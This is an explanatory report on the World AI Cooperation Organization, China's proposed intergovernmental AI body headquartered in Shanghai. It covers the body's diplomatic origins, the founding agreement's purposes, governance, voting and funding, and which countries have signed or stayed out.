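# The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai

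## What is WAICO, and how did China come to propose it?

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is an intergovernmental organisation for cooperation on artificial intelligence (AI) and its governance. China proposed it in July 2025, and its headquarters are to be in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026. They included China, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia, according to *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) by Xinhua, China's state news agency. A month later there were 38 signatories, according to a South China Morning Post count cited in The Next Web's *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*. China's legislature approved ratification on 6 November 2026, when China still described WAICO as an organisation in preparation.

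WAICO is easily confused with WAIC, the World Artificial Intelligence Conference, which is held every July in Shanghai. According to the news outlet Sixth Tone, several Chinese ministries and the city government founded the conference in 2018 to connect AI companies, researchers and developers, whereas WAICO's members are states. China proposed WAICO at the 2025 conference, and the signing took place on the eve of the 2026 conference.

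### Treaty steps and the AI divide

WAICO is an intergovernmental organisation, a standing body that states create by treaty and join as members. It is to have a Council to make decisions and a Secretariat to carry them out. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026), described WAICO as an "independent" organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. "Independent" here means that WAICO is not a UN agency.

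States join such an organisation in stages. A government first signs the treaty, which records its agreement to the text and its intention to join. It then ratifies the treaty, formally consenting to be bound, usually after a parliamentary vote or other domestic approval. The treaty usually enters into force, and begins to bind its parties, once a set number of states have ratified it. This can take years from the first signature, so the number of signatories is a poor measure of how many states have taken on obligations.

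The AI divide is the gap between countries that can build and use advanced AI and those that cannot because they lack chips, data centres, data or trained people. Chinese texts also call it the intelligence divide. The usual remedy is help with training, technology, joint research and policy, which diplomats call capacity building. Most of the countries that are behind in AI belong to the Global South, the collective name for the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America, and China has made its case for WAICO mainly to them.

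### What already existed in July 2025

Several international bodies were already working on AI when China made its proposal. The oldest of these efforts began at the OECD, the Paris-based organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, whose members adopted AI Principles in 2019. On 15 June 2020, fourteen countries and the European Union founded the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) around human rights and democratic values, as the OECD's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* (2026) records. GPAI joined with the OECD in July 2024 and now has 46 member countries plus the EU. Its members include India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and the United States, but not China.

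China would also find it hard to join. According to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*, a candidate must adhere to the OECD's recommendation on AI, show that it actively promotes responsible AI grounded in human rights at home and abroad, be able to nominate competent experts, and pay €20,000 a year. Existing members then decide by consensus, so the United States alone could block China.

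The AI safety summits were more open to China. Governments and companies met at Bletchley Park in the United Kingdom in 2023, then in Seoul, and then in Paris, where the summit produced a nonbinding declaration. The fourth summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, was the first in the Global South, according to Nolan (2026), *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, in Fortune. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reports that China took part at Bletchley and signed the Paris declaration, which the United States declined to sign.

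UN member states had promised two new AI bodies in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024 but had not yet created them when China proposed WAICO. They did so a month later, on 26 August 2025, in the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). One is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts serve for three years in a personal capacity and write an annual report on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which brings governments, companies, academics and civil society together for up to two days a year. Neither body covers military AI or regulates anything, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The Assembly asked the Secretary-General to support both from existing resources, so they could study and discuss the AI divide but had little means of narrowing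 it. The Dialogue held its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to IISD, a sustainable development institute. WAICO's signing ceremony took place nine days later.

### The 2023 Initiative and the UN campaign

The Chinese policy that led to WAICO began on 18 October 2023 with the Global AI Governance Initiative. Xi Jinping, China's president, announced it in a speech to the third Belt and Road Forum, a gathering of countries in China's overseas infrastructure programme. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) the same day, and the initiative's full text followed on 20 October.

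China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) lists eleven recommendations. Many resemble those in Western statements of the period, including risk-based testing, explainable systems, human control, privacy, and no discrimination by ethnicity or gender. The political recommendations are more distinctive. China asked that every country have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever its size, strength or "social system", and that AI suppliers respect the sovereignty and laws of the countries they sell to. It opposed "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to hold other countries back, and disrupting the AI supply chain through monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures". Chinese diplomats use that last phrase for sanctions and export controls, and the United States was then restricting China's access to advanced chips.

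WAICO grew out of the last recommendation. In 2023 China called for a greater voice for developing countries and for help in bridging the AI divide, and it supported talks "within the United Nations framework to establish an international institution to govern AI". UN Secretary-General António Guterres, speaking in Shanghai in July 2026, called WAICO a "natural development" of the Initiative, Xinhua reported. That is a fair description of WAICO's aims, since equal access, help for poorer countries and opposition to exclusive clubs all carry over, but it fits the organization's form less well because WAICO stands outside the UN.

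China spent 2024 on the UN route. On 1 July 2024 the General Assembly adopted a resolution that China had tabled, the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024). It passed unanimously with 143 co-sponsors, by the count that Foreign Minister Wang Yi gave in New York that September. Wang (2024), in *Promoting Development for All and Bridging the AI Divide*, went on to describe what China had done since. Within two months of the vote it had run a workshop in Shanghai with the UN Secretariat, for participants from nearly 40 countries. He then announced an AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All, with ten actions in five areas:

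- AI and digital infrastructure
- the use of AI in industry
- literacy and training
- data, including language resources
- safety and the exchange of testing methods

Most of these were expressions of readiness to cooperate. The firmest was a promise to hold ten workshops and seminars, mainly for developing countries, by the end of 2025. Wang also proposed a "group of friends" on AI capacity building, an informal UN caucus. China later started it with Zambia, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

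This campaign gave China a base of supporters. China could cite a resolution with 143 sponsors, a caucus with an African partner and a record of courses held. But Wang still said that a governance mechanism open to all countries should be created "within the U.N. framework".

### Li Qiang's proposal of 26 July 2025

Ten months later China proposed an organisation of its own. On Wednesday 23 July 2025 the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, which aimed to spread American AI among allies and listed countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies among its policy actions. On Saturday 26 July Premier Li Qiang opened WAIC in Shanghai before more than 1,000 representatives. They came from more than 40 countries and international organisations, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). Newspapers around the world presented the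 Chinese proposal and the American plan as rival offers, though three days is too short for one to have been a reply to the other.

Li's argument concerned both the risks of AI and access to it. He named machine hallucinations, deepfakes and the proliferation of AI as risks, and asked for a consensus on how to balance development against security. According to Xinhua's *Chinese premier calls for early formation of global AI governance framework* (2025), he said AI must remain a tool under human control. On access, Goh (2025), in the Reuters report *China proposes new global AI cooperation organisation*, quoted his warning that AI could become the "exclusive game" of a few countries and companies. Li also complained that global governance was "still fragmented", with large differences between countries in their concepts and rules. He listed the shortage of AI chips and limits on the exchange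 of talent among the bottlenecks. He did not name the United States. He said China would share its experience and products, above all with the Global South.

Public accounts of the speech contained little about the organisation, and the detail came from officials around it. Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu told a roundtable of more than 30 countries, including Germany, South Korea, Qatar, South Africa and Russia, that China wanted practical cooperation and was considering Shanghai for the headquarters. A day later, unnamed sources gave a fuller version in Xinhua's *Chinese government proposes creation of global AI cooperation organization* (2025). Countries would use the organisation as a platform for joint innovation, and China would help the Global South build its capacity and its own AI industries. Members would align their development strategies, governance rules and technical standards,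 and would "gradually" arrive at a global framework and international standards while respecting differences in national policy. On 28 July, Cao's China Daily report *Nation helps to boost AI development, governance* (2025) attributed much of the same language to Ma by name, so the anonymous version is a reliable guide to the official position.

Shanghai was only "tentatively" the seat, and the announcements contained no draft treaty, membership or voting rules, budget or timetable. China said it was ready to discuss arrangements with countries "willing to join". The name was not yet settled either, and English-language state media referred to both a "world" and a "global" AI cooperation organisation, in lower case.

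That phrase marks the change from 2024. Unlike a UN institution, an independent organisation does not need the assent of a body to which the United States belongs, only states willing to join. Chinese statements that week gave no reason for the move. A likely reason is that the UN talks, led by Spain and Costa Rica, were heading towards a panel to write reports and a forum for discussion, neither of which is the "institution to govern AI" in the 2023 text.

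### The thirteen-point Action Plan

The conference also released the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025) on 26 July. The plan's thirteen points do not mention the proposed organisation, although press reports often treat the two as a pair. The points are appeals to "all parties", with no deadlines or assigned duties.

Points 1 to 7 are mostly about development: applications in industry, farming, health and education; computing infrastructure; open-source communities; shared data; and energy-saving models. In point 8, China backed technical standards and named the International Telecommunication Union and two other existing standards bodies. In point 9, it asked governments to adopt reliable AI in public services and regularly assess its safety. In point 10, on safety, China wanted risk assessment with tiered management, a system for testing and evaluating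 AI, information sharing and emergency response on AI threats, and ways to trace AI services to prevent misuse. Point 12 returns to the AI divide, which leading countries could address through measures such as joint laboratories, training programmes, shared datasets and mutual recognition of safety assessments. In point 13, China supported dialogue among companies, think tanks and researchers.

In point 11, China named the UN as "the main channel" and supported the early operation of two UN bodies, the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue. On the same day, Li's speech included a proposal for a third body, outside the UN. These positions are compatible if the new organisation does the practical work of point 12 and leaves the global debate to the UN, but they are harder to reconcile if it also writes rules and standards, which Xinhua's sources had listed among its goals.

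### From the UN to Gyeongju

American policy hardened over the following weeks. On 5 August 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, told ministers from APEC, the forum of 21 Asia-Pacific economies, that the United States meant to be the "global partner of choice" in AI. In *Remarks by Director Kratsios at the APEC Digital and AI Ministerial Meeting*, Kratsios (2025) presented this as an offer of American AI exports. At the UN Security Council on 24 September he rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI outright. At the same meeting, Ma Zhaoxu attacked "high fences around a small yard", a reference to American export controls. CSIS found that the United States was alone in its opposition there. Most other governments wanted some form of multilateral cooperation, but that did not mean they wanted a new organisation in Shanghai.

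Xi first spoke publicly about the proposal on 1 November 2025, at the APEC leaders' meeting in Gyeongju, South Korea. *Jointly Forging a Sustainable and Brighter Future* (Xi, 2025), the full text of the speech, gives the proposal one sentence and also covers green energy, trade and ageing populations. The organisation's name was capitalised by then. Xi hoped it would provide "public goods on AI", meaning benefits open to every country, through cooperation on development strategies, governance rules and technological standards. He also made the familiar case that AI should serve people in all countries and be "beneficial, safe and fair", and said China would work with APEC members to improve AI literacy and bridge the divide in the region. He did not mention Shanghai or a date.

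Reuters' *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at APEC* (2025) presented this as a plan for an AI governance body that could set rules. Xi's own wording was softer. He spoke of cooperation on rules, which might mean anything from exchanging information to negotiating binding standards.

Trump had flown home before the leaders' session, after meeting Xi and agreeing a one-year truce on some trade and technology controls. Reuters contrasted Xi's proposal with Washington's existing refusal to regulate AI through international bodies, and its report includes no response from any other leader. TechInformed reported that the leaders jointly endorsed an APEC AI Initiative for 2026 to 2030 to support AI capacity in the region. This let them back capacity building without taking a position on a Chinese-led organisation.

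The United States opposed international AI institutions but was more willing to sign declarations. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, Kratsios said "We totally reject global governance of AI", according to Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'*. The United States still signed the summit's main statement, as did China, according to Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, dismissed the statement as "another round of generic voluntary promises", which may be why both countries could sign it.

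On 17 June 2026, four weeks before the signing ceremony, the press office of China's cabinet (the State Council Information Office) held a press conference on a white paper about global governance. Covering the event, the state broadcaster CGTN (2026) said that China was accelerating the establishment of WAICO. Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that all parties were welcome to join. The official justification was still multilateralism, joint contribution for shared benefit and an answer to the call of the Global South, in almost the same words that Xinhua's unnamed sources had used the previous July.

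## What does the founding agreement say WAICO will do, and how will it be run?

The founding agreement sets up WAICO as a body for cooperation on civilian AI that any state may join. It gives members few enforceable duties. Members have yet to settle much of what will matter in practice, including the size of the budget and who will run the Secretariat. Magliveras (2026), a professor of public international law at the University of the Aegean in Greece, went through the agreement article by article in August 2026. SESEC, a European project that follows standards policy in China, gives a shorter summary in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*.

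### Purposes and functions

Besides the UN Charter, the principles in the official summary, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026), are a "people-centered" approach and "extensive consultation, joint contribution and shared benefits", a formula Chinese diplomats use for many international projects. The aim is for AI to develop in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction", which echoes Xi's wording at Gyeongju. SESEC's summary also lists respect for national sovereignty and civilizational diversity, which presumably means that each government will keep making its own AI law. Neither summary mentions human rights or democracy, the values on which GPAI was founded.

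Magliveras identifies four purposes in Article 2. Members are to develop AI with a human-centric approach and make it available to all. They are to cooperate more widely and create an "open, fair, just and non-discriminatory environment" for AI's development. They are to narrow the AI divide by making AI technologies and services more accessible. They are also to address AI's risks together while promoting safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy AI.

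The phrase about a non-discriminatory environment is the closest these purposes come to China's complaint about export controls. It is much milder than China's attack on "unilateral coercive measures" in the 2023 Initiative. Nothing in Magliveras's account suggests that a member could use it to claim access to another country's chips, and the United States has not signed the agreement.

Article 3 limits WAICO to civilian AI and gives it six functions:

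- to build a platform that matches supply with demand among members
- to strengthen international cooperation on capacity building
- to align members' strategies, rules and technical standards for AI, seek agreement on policy, make systems interoperable and exchange best practices
- to strengthen scientific and technical cooperation and encourage a shared open-source ecosystem
- to promote global AI governance and convergence with the UN process
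- to cooperate with other international organisations

WAICO is limited to civilian AI, as are the two new UN bodies. Magliveras mentions no definition of "civilian", though armies and hospitals can use the same chips and many of the same models.

The list is broad enough for members to have different ideas of what WAICO is for. The Regional Commonwealth in the Field of Communications (RCC), which brings together communications authorities from post-Soviet states, published its own summary the day after the signing. That summary, *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), gives the main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems interoperable and supporting open source. Capacity building, which China puts first, is not among them.

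### The three work priorities

China's order of priorities became public three days after the signing, when *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (孙 and 周, 2026), a Xinhua report based on unnamed officials, described three areas of work. SESEC gives the same three in English.

WAICO's first task is to build capacity through policy exchange, technical cooperation, training and joint research, so that developing countries benefit equally from AI. For example, it could teach engineers from several health ministries to adapt an open-source model to local languages and run it on their clinics' modest hardware. China has run broadly similar workshops since 2024, so this part of the programme has the most experience behind it.

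WAICO's next task is to match supply with demand. Suppose that a farm ministry wants to identify crop diseases from phone photographs. It could register the need with WAICO, which would look for an institute or company in another member state with a suitable model, and perhaps for a third country with spare computing capacity. Xinhua links this work to "AI+", China's label for spreading AI through industry and public services, and says it should produce practical results that people can access. Such matching is close to trade promotion. SESEC notes that most members have limited technological capabilities, so much of the supply would probably be Chinese.

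The remaining priority is to support the United Nations by helping to carry out the Global Digital Compact and the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's development targets for 2030. WAICO could, for instance, help officials from small countries prepare for the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, or design a training course to address a gap identified by the UN's scientific panel. Such help could be useful because the UN bodies have to work within existing resources.

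The three priorities were less specific than Wang Yi's 2024 promise of workshops. None came with a sum of money, a number of trainees or a deadline.

### What changed after July 2025

China emphasised rule-making more when it first proposed the organisation. Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu said the organisation would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. Xinhua's sources that week also named international standards as a goal.

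By July 2026, drafting guidelines was no longer on the list of priorities. Article 3 still includes aligning rules and standards, but groups it with sharing best practices in one of its six functions. Officials kept to these priorities in the autumn. On 9 November, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that WAICO would focus on practical cooperation and capacity building for the Global South (曹 and 孙, 2026, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, Xinhua). He described building a just and equitable system of global AI governance as a long-term goal.

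It is unclear how large this shift is, and it may be mostly a change of emphasis. The remark about guidelines comes from a second-hand report, and other accounts had Ma talking about aligning rules, which is close to what Article 3 provides. Still, the 2026 priorities describe something closer to a training body with some standards work, whereas the 2025 coverage suggested that WAICO would mainly set standards.

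China also said that joining WAICO would not affect a country's cooperation with third parties or place "unnecessary" constraints on its AI development, 孙 and 周 reported. Many developing countries buy technology from both China and the United States, so they had an obvious reason to want the first assurance. The second is weaker than it looks, because it still allows constraints that members might later consider necessary.

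Two things hardly moved. Any willing government can still apply to join, and Shanghai, the tentative choice in 2025, is now the seat.

### Members, observers and votes

The table sets the main provisions beside the points that members have still to decide, or that neither Magliveras nor SESEC describes.

| Matter | Provision | Open or not described |
|---|---|---|
| Membership (Article 10) | Open to all states; the Council approves applications | How the Council will judge an application |
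| Observers | The Council may admit any non-member state or intergovernmental organisation | What observers may do |
| Council (Article 6) | Takes the decisions and elects a chairperson at its annual plenary session | The chairperson's powers |
| Voting (Article 7) | Consensus first, then a two-thirds majority | Detailed rules of procedure |
| Secretariat (Article 5) | Carries out the Council's decisions | Its head, and how members will choose one |
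| Subsidiary bodies (Articles 5 and 6) | The Council may create them, along with working groups | Which ones, and who will sit on them |
| Budget (Article 9) | Annual contributions, outside funding and project revenue | All amounts; the financial regulations |
| Entry into force (Article 15) | Three ratifications | When most signatories will ratify |
| Withdrawal (Article 17) | Written notice of at least one year | |
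| Amendment and disputes | | Whether the agreement has clauses on either |

Article 10 sets no criteria for membership. Unlike a candidate for GPAI, a state that applies to WAICO needs only the Council's approval. If the ordinary voting rule applies to applications, no single member could block one.

The countries that signed in Shanghai became founding members, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). China has since extended founding status to states that joined after the ceremony. Magliveras mentions no special rights for founders. Founding status also does not make a country a full member in law. Magliveras counts only states that have ratified when he works out how many could take part in a vote.

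SESEC's description of observers covers states and intergovernmental organisations, so the United States or the European Union could follow WAICO's work without joining. It does not mention companies, universities or civil society groups. These might still be able to take part through the working groups, but the Council would decide whether to allow it.

All members appear to sit in the Council, since its quorum is two-thirds of all member states. They first try to reach consensus. If it "cannot be reached after every effort has been exhausted", two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide. The chairperson must be elected with "due regard to equitable geographical distribution", which suggests that the post should move between regions, though Magliveras reports no rule requiring this.

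If all 38 signatories ratified, 26 would make a quorum, and 18 of those 26 could pass a decision, which is slightly less than half the membership. If all 38 voted, 26 would have to vote in favour and 13 could block. Magliveras describes no veto and no extra votes for large states or large contributors. China would therefore need at least twelve other members to vote with it to block a proposal at a full meeting, whatever influence it has as host.

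The Secretariat may matter more from day to day than the full Council, which has to meet only once a year. Between meetings, a secretariat usually prepares the agenda, drafts papers and hires staff. SESEC reported that WAICO was still finalising its leadership, and Magliveras does not describe how members will appoint the Secretariat's head, how long that person will serve or how far staff posts will be shared among countries. These are large gaps for a body that works mainly through courses and projects.

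### Money

Members will pay annual contributions on a scale that the Council sets, starting from the contribution classes of the Universal Postal Union (UPU), the UN agency that coordinates international mail. The UPU has ten classes and an additional one for the least developed countries. The Council may also consider a member's level of development and capacity to pay.

Magliveras finds it unclear why the drafters chose this model. They may have chosen it for convenience, since almost every country belongs to the UPU and so already has a class. WAICO's members would then not have to negotiate a new scale. The UPU also earns fees for some services and accepts voluntary contributions for extra programmes, which is similar to the mix of funding Article 9 allows.

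WAICO may accept money from governments, international organisations, companies, individuals and other entities. It may also keep "lawful revenue generated from cooperative projects", which Magliveras interprets as allowing it to sell services to members and non-members. For example, an AI company could pay for a training centre, and WAICO could charge a government for help with a national data project.

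The Council must approve any outside funding, which must not prejudice, restrict, distort or alter WAICO's purposes or functions. These are sensible safeguards against a donor who wants to redirect the work. But Magliveras mentions no limit on how much one donor may give and no rule about companies that hope to win business through the matching platform. Any such rules would most naturally go in the financial regulations, which the Council has yet to adopt.

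### Starting, leaving and changing the terms

The agreement enters into force after only three ratifications, so the organisation will probably start early, without waiting for the slowest parliaments among its signatories. China's legislature was the first to approve ratification. The NPC Standing Committee's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026) is one sentence long and contains no reservation, so China accepted the text as it stood.

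Magliveras sees a danger in such a low threshold. WAICO could begin with three members, two of which would form a quorum, and he concludes that a single vote in favour could then carry a decision. That is right only if the other member present abstains, because a two-thirds majority of two votes is both of them. His figure for 29 members is also slightly off. He has 13 votes carrying a decision, but a two-thirds majority of a 20-member quorum is 14. His larger worry still holds, because two states could run the organisation between them and, with all three present, could outvote the third.

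The Council still has to adopt the rules of procedure and the financial regulations, set the scale of contributions and elect a chairperson. The first few members could do all of this before most signatories have ratified. Later members could try to reopen those decisions, but they would need a two-thirds majority if the early members objected, so signatories that care about such details have a reason to ratify soon. Magliveras supposes the organisers hope for almost simultaneous ratification, which would avoid the problem but is not guaranteed.

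A member can leave WAICO by giving written notice and naming a departure date at least a year ahead. It must still meet the obligations it has already taken on, including any unpaid contributions.

Neither Magliveras nor SESEC describes how members could amend the agreement or settle a dispute about its meaning. If a treaty has no amendment clause, general treaty law normally lets the parties change it by agreement, and the change binds only those that accept it. If a state worries that WAICO might later acquire regulatory powers, an amendment procedure that required that state's consent would protect it better than any assurance from officials.

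### Safety, the UN and binding rules

WAICO's purposes include safety, and its members are to address AI's "risks, challenges and impacts" together. But none of the six functions Magliveras lists is specifically about safety, such as testing models, investigating accidents or warning other countries about a dangerous system. The three work priorities do not mention safety either. China's 2025 Action Plan was more specific about testing and emergencies.

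Members could still take up AI safety. Best practices might include methods for testing a model before release, and aligning governance rules might include setting common safety requirements. The Council could also set up a working group on risk. Outlook Business reported that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton supported an international consortium to deal with emerging risks at the 2025 Shanghai conference. A subsidiary body of WAICO could do part of that job, but members would have to create it, and countries other than China with leading AI companies would have to agree to work with it.

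The agreement calls for "convergence" with the UN but doesn't make clear which side should adapt to the other. WAICO might adjust its work to what UN members agree, or develop common positions and take them into UN talks. 孙 and 周 reported only that members would explore cooperation with the UN and regional bodies.

Magliveras thinks WAICO could become important here because the UN is not working on an AI treaty. If WAICO produced binding rules, he argues, the UN could hardly leave it out of the Global Dialogue, and WAICO's work would have to be a cornerstone of any legal text drafted by the UN's scientific panel. The panel is very unlikely to draft such a text, since UN members set it up to write reports and did not ask it to draft law.

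The first half depends on whether WAICO can make binding rules at all. Magliveras believes it could do so through binding principles and guidelines, without a further treaty. But he cites no article that gives the Council this power, and the functions in Article 3 consist of aligning, coordinating, promoting and sharing. An international organisation has only the powers its members grant it, expressly or by implication. The Council can bind members on internal matters such as contributions, but it is much harder to find a basis for a two-thirds vote that would require a dissenting government to change its AI law. That government could also invoke the principle of sovereignty.

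Neither Magliveras nor SESEC describes any means of enforcement, such as a right to inspect laboratories or data centres, a duty on members to disclose what their companies are building, or a penalty for countries that ignore a common standard. WAICO's rules could still have effects without legal force, because a government that receives training, software and equipment built to one technical standard has a practical reason to keep using that standard.

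## Who has joined, who has stayed out, and is WAICO operating yet?

China counts 38 founding members of WAICO, most of them in Asia and Africa. The list of 37 members that SESEC published does not include the United States, Japan, India or any EU country. WAICO does not appear to be operating yet. China approved the founding agreement on 6 November 2026 and Russia on 18 November, but the agreement is not in force unless a third state has also ratified it.

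### The signing and the speeches

Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China on 16 July 2026, the day before WAIC opened. Laos and Pakistan sent deputy prime ministers who are also their foreign ministers, and Indonesia sent its coordinating minister for economic affairs, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Other governments treated the signing more as a technology matter. Kazakhstan's signatory was a deputy prime minister who also runs its AI ministry. Brazil sent Esther Dweck, the minister for management and innovation in public services, according to Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026). Oman sent an undersecretary for communications and information technology (Ameerudheen, 2026, *Oman signs agreement establishing global AI cooperation body*).

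Accounts differ on who signed for Russia. The Chinese ministry names Maxim Oreshkin, deputy chief of staff in the presidential office. *Более 25 стран договорились о создании организации по сотрудничеству в сфере ИИ* (2026), published in the Russian government's newspaper, Российская газета, names the digital development minister, Maksut Shadayev.

Xi Jinping announced WAICO's establishment the next day at the opening of the conference. Xinhua quoted him as calling it "an important milestone in the history of AI development" and a major Chinese move to respond to the call of the Global South.

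Xi also made concrete promises, according to a summary that Caixin Global labels as AI-generated. Over five years, China would offer developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses. It would also set up centres for applying AI with regional groupings such as ASEAN, the African Union and BRICS, and provide its "Mazu" early weather warning system to 30 countries. These were China's commitments, and it can carry them out whether or not WAICO is running. The training offer comes to 1,000 places a year, or seven or eight per country if about 130 developing countries shared them equally.

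António Guterres attended both the signing and the conference. He said AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies" and that every nation needs a seat at the table. This echoed Li's 2025 complaint about an "exclusive game" and suited Guterres's hosts. But WAICO, with 29 signatories, did not meet his standard of including every nation. According to Caixin Global, Guterres also praised China's open-source models and asked for affordable computing power and mutually recognised standards for testing models, identifying risks and assigning liability.

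He also had UN projects to promote. More than 20 countries, including China, had joined a network the UN had started for AI capacity building, and the UN would soon propose a global fund for AI development. If the fund is set up, poorer countries could get the kind of help WAICO offers without joining it.

Many more delegations came to Shanghai than signed the agreement. Official representatives of 102 countries and international organisations attended the conference, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026). That figure includes both states and organisations, so it does not show how many governments attended without signing.

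### Eight later signatures and an unnamed member

Eight more countries signed through diplomatic channels in Beijing two weeks later. Dominica (not the Dominican Republic) signed on 30 July, and Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania followed on 31 July. Ministers signed for Brunei and Togo, the acting head of the embassy signed for Vietnam, and ambassadors signed for the other five. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) gives the names and dates.

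SESEC puts the resulting 37 members into four regions, with Russia in Asia.

| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30 or 31 July 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam | 16 |
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Republic of the Congo, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo | 13 |
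| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica | 5 |
| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia | 3 |
| **All regions** | **29** | **8** | **37** |

On 9 November, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said WAICO had 38 founding members, 曹 and 孙 reported. He did not name them, and the 38th remains unidentified. The South China Morning Post had already counted 38 signatories by mid-August, so the 38th country probably signed in the first half of that month, unless SESEC overlooked an earlier signature. It is more likely to be a smaller state, because China would probably have publicised the accession of a country as prominent as India or Saudi Arabia.

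The 37 members cover "nearly half" of the world's territory and population, according to a Chinese estimate cited by SESEC. That is roughly right for territory, mainly because of Russia, China and Brazil. But by ordinary population figures, the members have closer to two-fifths of the world's people, and more than two-fifths of those people live in China.

### Who is missing

None of the G7 countries (the United States, Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom, Germany, France and Italy) is on SESEC's list. South Korea, Australia and Israel are also missing. The three European members are outside the EU, although Serbia and Georgia are candidates to join.

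India is the most notable developing country missing from WAICO. The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO), a security grouping led by China and Russia, had ten members when China proposed WAICO, and all of them except India have signed. In BRICS, the group of large emerging economies, Brazil, Russia, South Africa, Ethiopia, Indonesia and Iran have joined China, but India, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates are not on the list.

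Oman is the only Gulf monarchy to have signed. Qatar has not, nor have Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which are spending heavily on AI data centres. Qatar, Germany and South Korea all took part in Ma Zhaoxu's roundtable on the proposal in July 2025, so countries that showed interest did not always sign.

WAICO has done better in Southeast Asia, where seven of ASEAN's eleven members have signed. Singapore, the Philippines, Thailand and Timor-Leste have not, but a country can stay out without being hostile. Thailand's prime minister, Anutin Charnvirakul, spoke at the Shanghai conference and welcomed China's participation in a Thai platform for sharing intelligence across borders, according to Caixin Global.

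Nigeria and Egypt are the most populous African countries that have not joined. In Latin America, Mexico, Argentina, Colombia and Chile have not joined either. Xi promoted the proposal at APEC in November 2025, but when the forum's leaders met in Shenzhen, China, a year later, only six of its 21 members were on SESEC's list: China, Russia, Indonesia, Malaysia, Brunei and Vietnam.

### What governments have said about joining

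Most of the reasons governments gave for joining were general. Ethiopia's innovation ministry said membership reflected the country's "growing commitment" to AI, digital transformation and international technology cooperation, according to Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026). Geo News' *Pakistan joins global AI cooperation body as founding member* (2026) reports that Pakistan pledged support for AI cooperation across the Global South and for efforts to bridge the AI divide. Both statements closely follow China's description of WAICO, and neither names a project the government hopes to get from membership.

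Cambodian Prime Minister Hun Manet was more specific. He asked for practical results, including wider access to advanced models and computing power for developing countries, according to Caixin Global. WAICO could arrange training with a modest budget, but providing computing power would be harder because it is expensive and, as Li had complained in 2025, AI chips are scarce. Hun Manet also wanted AI to promote cooperation and not deepen geopolitical divisions.

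Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, told the conference that WAICO could become a leading international institution for AI, and offered to host its regional office for Central Asia. Four of the region's five countries have signed, all except Turkmenistan, so the office would have countries to serve. Tokayev also proposed a "digital bridge" with China under the Belt and Road Initiative, which would make WAICO one part of a closer technological relationship between the two countries.

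In November, Kazakov (2026) recalled in *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* that Russian Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Maria Zakharova had described AI as an additional area of cooperation between Moscow and Beijing. Российская газета gave a broader purpose, to prevent digital inequality from worsening as countries race to develop AI.

Politics probably matters too, though governments seldom say so. Russia, Iran and Cuba have long faced American sanctions and have an obvious interest in non-American technology. But that motive cannot explain the whole membership. Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, Malaysia and Vietnam all have important economic ties with the United States, and they risk little by joining while WAICO has no power to restrict whom they buy from.

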